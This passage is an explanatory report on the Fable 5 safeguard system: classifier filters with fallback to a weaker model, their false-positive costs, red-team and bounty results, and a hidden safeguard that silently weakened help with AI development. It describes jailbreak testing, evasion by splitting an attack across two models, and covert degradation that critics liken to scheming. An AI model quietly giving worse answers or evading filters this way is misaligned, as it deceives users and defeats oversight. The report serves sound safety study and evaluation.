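After a block, the web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send the request to Opus 4.8, a step called fallback, and show the user a notice naming the model that answered. The programming interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products, refuses by default and returns a reason, including a category that the customer's software can read. Customers can write their own code to try another model or switch on automatic fallback. In some other Anthropic products, fallback is always on and the software records each occurrence.

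Our developer would therefore probably get an answer from Opus 4.8, but not necessarily the proof, because Opus 4.8 has its own trained refusals and some cybersecurity filters. For work that could serve either defence or attack, Anthropic recommended using Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes those filters for approved security workers.

### What the filters cover and how Anthropic trained them

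At launch, the new filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. All of Anthropic's recent leading models already had a narrower filter for requests related to chemical and biological weapons, and the company added the new filters to it.

Anthropic designed the cybersecurity filter to catch exploit writing and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one computer to the next. The biology filter was broader still and sent most requests about biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered it "sometimes comically" broad.

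The filter on AI development was much narrower. It targeted work such as building software to pretrain large models or designing chips to run them, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. The filter was at first invisible to users, but Anthropic made it visible within days of the launch.

Anthropic first trained the cybersecurity classifier on conversations that broke its rules on hacking, which it had altered to resemble the kinds of jailbreak that worried it most. Over several rounds, it added further attacks generated by automated attackers. It gave extra weight to tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

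The filters follow a method that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block, and is separate from the document that describes Claude's values. Anthropic writes the rules and uses them to prepare examples for training the classifier. To change what a filter blocks, the company can revise the rules and retrain the classifier without changing Fable 5's weights.

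### The safety margin

A classifier can't sort every request correctly, so the developer has to choose which mistakes it would rather make. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a scale from clearly harmless requests to clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits. Ambiguous requests, such as searching a program for flaws, sit next to the harmful ones on this scale. They clearly concern security but might be defensive. Fable 5's filter was meant to block both groups. It also blocked the next band of requests, which were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band the safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

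A short calculation shows why a developer might knowingly block harmless requests. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_miss the cost of answering a harmful one. Blocking does less expected damage than answering when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Suppose the developer considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the filter should block a request even if it is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Fallback lowers the threshold further because a user who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 loses less than one who gets nothing, which makes C_block smaller. If fallback makes a wrongful block one tenth as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.01%. A developer that offers fallback can therefore justify a wider margin than one that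 refuses outright.

The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour, and Anthropic argues that a minor one may get a user into the margin without reaching anything dangerous. A universal jailbreak would unblock both the margin and the harmful region, so even with a wide margin, the filter still needs to be hard to bypass.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

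Even if a filter blocks only a small share of harmless requests, these false positives add up over a working day. The next two examples use illustrative rates, not measurements of Fable 5.

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. The chance that a session of 50 harmless requests includes at least one wrongful block is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

This treats the 50 decisions as independent, which they aren't in practice. Someone who writes memory-management software will spend all day using words and ideas that resemble an attacker's, while someone planning a holiday may never be blocked. The same overall rate could mean constant interruptions for a few professions and none for everyone else.

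The second example adds harmful requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful and the filter catches 99% of those, with the same 0.1% false positive rate. In 10 million requests, the results would be as follows.

| | Blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 blocked requests, or about 1%, are harmful. The filter works well, but harmless requests are so much more common that even the tiny share it wrongly blocks outnumbers all the harmful ones. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

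A single block is therefore weak evidence against a user. If a company with these rates suspended every account that set off the filter, nearly all the suspended users would be innocent. Passing the request to a weaker model is a milder response and better suited to such weak evidence.

A developer needs to look for patterns across many requests to find serious misuse, which is one reason Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep 30 days of traffic from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also planned to use the data to find false positives, and promised not to train models on it. The requirement itself was a drawback for harmless users, because some businesses had arrangements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. In September it again let eligible business customers use the model without retention while it prepared a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud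 account.

### How much ability the filters withhold

ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, provides the best measurement of what fallback removes. It uses 41 real flaws and divides progress on each into 16 steps, or "flags", from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes. Anthropic reported these averages for models without safeguards.

| Model | Flags out of 16, average | Share of flags collected |
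|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 10.75 | 78% |
| Mythos Preview | 9.90 | 69% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.44 | 34% |

Each figure in the last column is an average over three attempts per flaw, so it doesn't exactly match the column before it. In the runs behind the Mythos 5 figure, the testing software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. Without those prompts, the model averaged 10.44.

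Anthropic also tested Fable 5's filters on the same tasks. They fired in 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. That is less than a tenth of the 300 turns available, and the early turns often involve reading code and reproducing a known crash. The classifier may also need some evidence before it can recognise an attack. The security firm 10a Labs, which tested the filters for Anthropic, found that they responded to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its parts had appeared.

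Those early turns seem to give an attacker little. Anthropic ran a set of security tests with Fable 5 set to block requests without falling back to Opus 4.8, and the model made no progress on them. With fallback on, Opus 4.8 takes over, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on security tasks, so it published no separate security scores for Fable 5. None of these tests involved an attempt to evade the filters, so the conclusion applies only to people who don't try to get round them. Outside testers who did try found jailbreaks for some tasks.

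The protection also depends on the fallback model staying well behind the main one. Biology requests that Fable 5 can't answer now go to Claude Opus 5, which replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's newest Opus model in July. Security requests still went to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5.1 came out in September, which is understandable because Opus 5 is far better at writing working exploits. The main model had also improved by then, so Fable 5.1's filters have more to withhold than Fable 5's did. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 averaged 12.61 flags on ExploitBench and built a full exploit in 98% of its Firefox attempts.

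An older fallback model may answer requests that the newer model would refuse. According to paddo (2026), in the software blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with fallback behaved slightly worse in its alignment tests than Mythos 5.1 alone for this reason. The post also describes a test in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. The filters sent 64% of the requests to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came through that model's answers, and none through the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. The filters are supposed to trigger often in such a test, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. But it does show that a good fallback model must be hard to manipulate as well as weak at hacking, and an older model may be too easy to manipulate.

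Outside the filtered subjects, Fable 5 refuses about as often as Mythos 5, whether the requests are harmful or harmless. When Anthropic tested the models on harmless requests about sensitive topics, Fable 5 refused 0.01% with its filters and fallback switched on, and Mythos 5 refused 0.03%, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8.

These figures make Fable 5 look less restrictive than many of its users found it. The test counts refusals, but a request sent to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer. The test therefore doesn't measure the main drawback of this kind of filter, which is that some answers come from a weaker model.

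### The cost to harmless work

At launch, Anthropic reported fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is close to the 4.9% in the first illustration only by coincidence, because Anthropic's figure includes correct blocks and sessions of every length. It is also an average over all users, whose experience could range from almost no fallback for a novelist to fallback on most professional questions for a biologist.

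The filters initially became stricter and were loosened later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the June suspension, with an additional classifier to block one reported bypass technique. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

According to paddo, the operators of BridgeBench, an outside benchmark, reran its tests and traced the difference in results to the classifier, which was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8 while the model's weights stayed the same. Some users had concluded that Anthropic had weakened the model. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a brief news summary, mentions a fall of about 10 points since June on a benchmark called Apex Sway, with the largest drop on tasks that involved monitoring running software. Both accounts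 are second-hand, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a loss is consistent with what Anthropic said about its classifier.

The biology filter was the next to change. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. A precise filter is hard to build because beneficial and dangerous biology can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

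Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful requests and research that could be used for harm. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms or explain a biology lesson, and doctors could use it for more of their clinical work.

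The size of the improvement also indicates how imprecise the first filter was. If the tests used similar traffic before and after, about 85% of the biology requests originally passed to the weaker model were ones that Anthropic later decided Fable 5 could safely answer. The requests still passed on included virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

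In September, Fable 5.1 brought a similar change for security, allowing everyone to search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software is distributed. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have to work without it. Requests for penetration testing (a trial attack on a system) and exploit writing also still go to an Opus model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool, Claude Code, can expect the new cybersecurity filters to cause about 60% fewer interruptions per session than the previous filters did.

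Part of that drop came from the new rule, which no longer blocks requests to search source code for flaws. The classifier also seems to have become more accurate. Anthropic sampled security-related conversations from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and ran the filters on them. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. In another test, Fable 5.1's filters flagged all of Anthropic's harmful examples.

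Anthropic also says that it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin. This is compatible with the claim of fewer false positives because the system card for Fable 5.1 defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block", and the company does intend to block requests in the margin. A harmless request in the margin therefore leads to an interruption but doesn't count as a false positive. The number of interruptions per session is a better guide to what users experience.

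Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 partly measure how much the filters still reduce performance. The benchmark has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, with an emphasis on science and engineering, such as simulating physics or speeding up code for graphics chips. Anthropic reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two models have identical weights, so the filters are the obvious explanation for the 5.1-point gap. paddo quotes a footnote from Anthropic's launch page that attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened".

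The exact size of the gap is less certain. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, so the gap is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The footnote also refers to an earlier version of the filters, so the gap may be smaller with the version customers received. If the measured gap is accurate, the filters must have interfered with at least 5% of the attempts, because the model can't lose more than one success per attempt.

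Anthropic's description says the benchmark emphasises science and engineering, which suggests that much of the loss came from false positives. The post by paddo goes further and says that the benchmark contains no cybersecurity, so the whole loss fell on work the filters were not meant to affect. But Anthropic's description doesn't list every task, and some could involve security.

Other scores on the same launch page also reflect the filters. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its normal safeguards on, and when the safeguards intervened in a task, an older Opus model usually completed it. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs, tasks where the safeguards intervened scored zero. The published scores therefore measure the product that customers can buy, which sometimes uses Fable and sometimes Opus, and they probably understate what the underlying model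 could do.

Interruptions can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic's filters no longer apply when a customer switches to a rival model, so too many false positives can weaken the protection that the safety margin is supposed to provide.

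## How well the filters have held under attack

Fable 5's filters fired in almost every run of Anthropic's ExploitBench test, but nobody in those runs was trying to get past them. Before the June 2026 launch, Anthropic also had several groups attack the filters, a practice called red-teaming. Most got very little out of the model. The UK AI Security Institute got furthest and had its first success within a few hours.

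### The tests before Fable 5's launch

Anthropic tested the safeguards and reported the results in its system card for Fable 5. In most of the tests, attackers had to get the model to complete a set of hacking tasks, such as writing ransomware or breaking into a particular computer. Anthropic kept the tasks easy enough that the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually do them, so if an attacker failed, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

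| Tester | What it attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its launch filters | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, several harmful steps in a row on some attempts; no reliable way to complete a long task |
| Public bounty, run with the security firm Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one simpler task |
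| Private bounty, also with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt one earlier attack, about five more on another method | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No success |
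| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its launch filters | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

A filter's resistance to known jailbreaks is a poor guide to how well it will resist new ones. In the first and last rows, the unnamed partner got nothing from single requests, while the institute got answers to single questions within hours. The partner used jailbreaks that were already public, which a developer can train its classifier to recognise, whereas the institute developed a new one for this system.

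The institute was still working on its attack when Fable 5 came out, so its June findings describe an unfinished attempt. The institute thought changes already under way might let it complete long tasks too.

The automated attacker provides the best comparison between models because it tried the same tasks on each. The attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 that could try again after a block, got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their normal filters. Fable 5 completed 5%, a large improvement on both.

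Anthropic doesn't consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes the company calling the tasks "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage". Anthropic added that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic tasks. That is plausible, since a long attack gives the filter more to recognise. But the attacker was an older, weaker model than Fable 5, and a stronger model or one guided by an expert might do better.

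### What the testers could and couldn't do

Many of these results come from tests on Opus 4.8, which was used as a substitute for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier but a different probe, so the results apply to Fable 5 only if the two probes tend to miss the same attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems are similar but not identical.

The public bounty was also less intensive than its 100,000 attempts suggest. They were spread over roughly 1,000 hours, or about one attempt every 36 seconds. Participants had no direct programming access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The private bounty did use Fable 5, but it received few submissions because it was short and Anthropic screened participants. Anthropic later turned it into hourly paid work, partly because participants were likely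 to lose interest in such a difficult task.

The bounties' definition of success was also stricter than the institute's. Participants had to complete a task, and the model itself had to do all the key intellectual work. The institute also counted answers to single questions. This helps explain why the institute reported a jailbreak within hours when bounty participants had found no universal one.

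Testers also had advantages that criminals lack. When the institute tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in 2025, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, helpful-only models and its internal rules on biological misuse. It also let the institute read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and it switched off some protections so that the team could attack others separately. An outsider would probably need longer to find the same weaknesses. But a public product may attract thousands of attackers, who can keep trying for as long as it is on sale.

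### Why "none found" is weaker than "none exists"

A short calculation shows how much a run of failures can establish. Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of getting through, independently of the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 2,000 failed submissions in the private bounty are consistent with a filter that never fails, but also with one that lets through one in 1,000 attempts. Against the leakier filter, 2,000 attempts would all fail about 14% of the time, and someone who could automate 10,000 attempts would expect to get through about ten times. The probability that all 2,000 attempts fail drops below 5% only if the filter lets through more than about 0.15% of attempts, or one in 670.

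The calculation probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats attempts as independent draws with a fixed chance of success, which they are not. Many people may try variations on the same idea, and their failures are weak evidence about ideas nobody has tried. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, they can reuse or share it.

Earlier systems also suggest that determined attackers will find vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute has found them in every system it has tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model based on deep learning, the technique behind all current language models.

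Soon after Fable 5's release, SecurityWeek reported on a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also found no sign in recent usage that anyone had bypassed the filters to obtain truly dangerous material. These conclusions rest on Anthropic's own review, which would not include misuse that its monitoring missed. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a reported bypass also led to the US export controls in June.

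### What it helps to make attacks slow and expensive

Anthropic aims for its filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but doesn't promise that nobody will break them. It plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. The June results were mixed by that standard. The filters failed on single questions within hours, but mostly held up on long tasks during the roughly two days the institute spent on those tasks.

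To see why delay is useful, consider what an attacker pays for each harmful task:

cost per task = D / k + w

An attacker's cost per task is D/k + w, where D is the cost of finding a jailbreak, k is the number of tasks it works on before the developer blocks it, and w is the cost of the extra work each task requires. If a jailbreak costs $20,000 to find and works on only one task, that task costs $20,000 plus w. If it is universal and works on 200 tasks, each task costs $100 plus w. A filter that allows only narrow jailbreaks can therefore make large-scale abuse expensive, even though each narrow jailbreak succeeds.

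Quick repairs also help, because they reduce k and force the attacker to rework the attack. Trajectory Labs had developed its browser attack against an earlier version of the filters and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. In the meantime, a developer may notice an account that keeps setting off the filters. OpenAI says it may give such an account stricter limits or suspend it. Most opportunistic criminals would probably give up or use a less protected model.

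Delay is much less useful against a government or a wealthy criminal group, which can pay experts for weeks. It also protects little when one success would be enough to cause great harm. A developer can only fix a weakness it knows about, so a jailbreak that an attacker keeps secret and uses sparingly may keep working for a long time.

Automation could also make jailbreaks easier to find. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems of the time. Trajectory Labs then spent about five days trying the same method on Fable-style filters. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. The newer filters seem to have made the method harder to use, although this was a small test by one firm.

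### How the time needed has changed

Some protections have become much harder to break. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the newer one. According to a British government statement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours.

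The increase applied only to certain kinds of harmful request. Companies have put most of their effort into preventing a few kinds of serious misuse, and their protections against other harmful requests are much weaker. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, reports that the time needed also varies between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours for their latest models. The talk doesn't name the companies, so it doesn't show where Google's filters, for instance, fall in that range.

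In the spring of 2026, testers could still get past a model's safeguards within hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak drew forbidden answers to every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including requests that required many steps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The two reports probably describe the same test.

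The institute warned against comparing those six hours with the more than two days it spent on Fable 5 without reliably completing a long task. It had to adapt its methods to long tasks, and the time that took did not measure how strong Fable 5's filters were or how they compared with others. Its tests show a clear increase from minutes to hours for the best-protected requests. An increase from hours to days is possible, but the evidence is much weaker.

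Safeguards against biological misuse have shown similar weaknesses. The AI Security Institute tested them with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and says this work revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The companies could then repair them, which is a good reason to let a government team attack the filters, but the findings also mean that the developers' own testing had missed a great deal.

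### Results since June

The filters mostly held in the September tests of Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws, sending the model more than 6,500 requests. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.

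An automated attacker run by Gray Swan produced no working exploit in 24 scenarios that each contained flawed code. In a separate set of conversations, it obtained useful information for 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. Anthropic revised its own automated test, reran it on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and found them about equally resistant.

These firms attacked Fable 5.1 itself, which removes the doubt about using Opus 4.8 as a substitute. But they did not include the UK institute, whose attack in June had gone furthest. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That is a narrower claim than having found no jailbreak, because under Anthropic's draft severity scale a critical jailbreak must be broad, powerful, and easy to find and use.

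The Fable 5.1 results don't automatically apply to Fable 5.2. Each new model needs its own probe, so the filter has to be tested again.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It first tested the model's trained refusals with the filters switched off, using hostile prompts written by other AI models.

| Subject of the hostile prompts | GPT-5.5 refused | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
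|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, most severe requests | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |

The attacking models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those older models would fail less often in ordinary use than their low scores suggest. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes the improvement more convincing. About one hostile cybersecurity prompt in twelve still succeeded, though in the public product those answers would also have to get past the filters.

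How much a second layer adds depends on whether the same attacks get past both. If one attack in ten gets past the refusals and, independently, one in ten gets past the filter, only one in a hundred gets past both. If the same attacks defeat both layers, one in ten still gets through. This is why OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers.

OpenAI then tested Astra and its filters together. Jailbreaks known from earlier models didn't lead to qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's automated search for new jailbreaks found several that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has put countermeasures in place and is still testing them. One measured part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. Much of the internal testing could also use Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's safeguard rules,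 which outsiders can't see.

Four private firms also attacked Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had stopped them. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI meant to block while leaving the model able to do the work well. OpenAI's own search had turned up new weaknesses in the system, though the two searches may have used different standards and different versions of the filters. Even so, the contrast shows that whether a search finds any weaknesses can depend greatly on who is looking and what they have to work with.

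A filter can also fail to recognise a harmful request. The non-profit SecureBio compiled biology requests that it thought a model should refuse, and Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio has noted that answers counted as failures in this test can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so the 17.1% of requests that Astra didn't refuse isn't a rate of serious leaks.

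The models behind the filters keep becoming more capable. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved a simulated company network in which the designers had not deliberately planted any weaknesses. The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, so the tests did not measure how well those safeguards work. But they show that a successful jailbreak could now give an attacker much more capability than it would have a year earlier.

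### Work that no single filter can stop

Even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not prevent all misuse, because people can use more than one model. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions with Fable 5.1, the testers produced a working exploit. They divided the work into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, then used a less capable second model for the steps that turned the results into an attack. When the testers told Fable 5.1 what they were trying to do, its filters blocked the request.

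It isn't clear how much Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results on their own. This is plausible for the flaws in the test, which were all publicly documented, including one that had been famous since 2021. Running the weaker model alone on the same tasks would show how much Fable 5.1 added for those flaws. It might add more for a new and difficult flaw, because its harmless-looking answers could contain the part that the weaker model couldn't work out.

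When an attack is split into separate requests, each answer may be harmless by itself, so a stricter filter could do little without blocking a lot of ordinary programming. Only someone who can see all the answers and what the person does with them can recognise the attack. Anthropic stores traffic for 30 days, which may help it spot such attacks. OpenAI assesses the risk of whole operations because a user can spread permitted steps over several sessions, accounts and products.

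Neither company can see what happens on another company's servers or on a private computer. The second model may belong to a competitor, or it may be a downloaded model that someone has already trained not to refuse. A filter then helps only if the attack includes a step that the unfiltered model can't do and that looks suspicious when someone asks the stronger model for it. As freely available models improve, fewer attacks will depend on such a step.

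## Restrictions hidden from the user

When one of Fable 5's filters blocks a request, the user gets a notice, so an attacker learns that the attempt failed. At its launch on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that lowered the quality of its help with building frontier language models, and users could not see when it was active. Anthropic gave up the secrecy the next day, after protests from AI researchers, including some who usually side with the company on safety.

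### What the system card disclosed

Anthropic described the safeguard in section 1.5 of its system card. The safeguard covered pretraining software, chip design and the systems that spread training over many computers. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, quotes the original wording: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The model would keep answering, but less effectively.

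Some press accounts described this restriction incorrectly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that the program would default to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described requests being quietly rerouted. Fable 5 fell back to another model only for its other restricted subjects, including distillation, and it notified the user when it did.

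The disclosure was easy to miss in a 319-page document. Anthropic's launch announcement listed only the three areas with visible filters and promised to tell users about every fallback. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the omission misleading. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the disclosure.

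Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mainly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These percentages are small because they are measured across all customers. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for less than 0.1% of the total, so roughly 30% or more of their requests would have received weakened answers. AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer, which would lower that share, but the safeguard could still have often affected the people Anthropic was targeting.

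### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods as examples but did not specify which of them it used.

Prompt modification changes the user's request before the model receives it. The software might add an instruction to give only general advice, or leave out a detail.

A steering vector changes the model's activations. To make one, researchers can record the activations for two sets of text, such as expert answers and superficial ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, v, that points from expert towards superficial. While the model works, the software adds a multiple of v to the activations h at one or more layers:

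h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. At zero nothing changes, and a moderate value makes superficial answers more likely. If α is too large, the text stops making sense.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A common version replaces a large table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. A 4,096-by-4,096 W contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training the extra weights on mediocre engineering advice would make the model give more of it, and the software could apply them only to flagged requests. If Anthropic used this method, the effective weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed slightly while the extra weights were active.

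Weakening a model in one subject without disturbing anything else proved difficult. Anthropic reports in section 7.6 of the system card that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. The company treated this as a question of model welfare, meaning the possibility that an AI system has experiences that matter morally. It then tracked distress through outward signs and probes of the model's activations. The version it launched caused no increase in distress compared with the model without the safeguard.

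Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and Anthropic considered the central ones resolved by the launch. Mythos 5 said it preferred the later, visible version but still had some concerns. It is hard to know what these answers reveal about any experience the model may have, and Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. The reasoning failures are easier to interpret, and they show that at least the early prototypes did more than make Fable a little less useful to rival developers.

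### The case for hiding it

After the launch, an Anthropic spokesperson also cited national security as a reason for restricting this work at all, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips.

Anthropic's developer account explained the secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). According to Anthropic, a visible safeguard takes time to make robust enough to withstand probing, while a hidden one can have a narrower target. Hiding the safeguard therefore allowed the company to release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives, by its account.

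The point about probing is valid but limited. Many automated attacks improve by learning whether each attempt worked, and with a notice the attacker knows immediately. Suppose Fable completes a certain kind of engineering task 80% of the time at full strength and 70% of the time when weakened. Someone who could see only the results would need about 290 attempts at full strength and another 290 at the weakened level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. One commenter on the LessWrong post predicted that China would recognise the weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because a developer that had never seen the full model's work on AI research would have no baseline.

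The more a hidden safeguard weakens the model, the easier it is to detect. If the success rate fell from 80% to 30%, about a dozen attempts at full strength and a dozen at reduced strength would be enough to detect the drop. A hidden safeguard is therefore hardest to detect by probing when it weakens the model only slightly, which also limits how much it can slow a rival down.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also argues that if hidden safeguards are harder to get round, it is odd that Anthropic did not use them for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do more immediate damage. One possible reason is that they could harm legitimate users. A security team that received a deliberately poor review of its software might leave a serious flaw unrepaired. But the same risk is an argument against giving AI researchers deliberately poor advice, even if the consequences would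 usually be milder.

### What the critics objected to

Weakened answers that are hard to detect affect honest users as much as attackers. If a researcher followed Fable's advice and the experiment failed, the researcher could not tell whether the idea was bad, the model had made an ordinary mistake or the safeguard had weakened the answer. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the model in his own profession, and he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned".

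The LessWrong post compares the safeguard to scheming, in which an AI system appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing another goal. Here the company would be causing the deception, but it would look the same to the user. Anthropic's system card lists a related danger, that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. thezvi sees a tension between that concern and a safeguard designed to make the model less useful to those developers. Critics who spoke of "sabotage" went further than the system card, which described less effective help and did not mention planting errors. Users had no way to check whether the model was planting errors or only helping less effectively.

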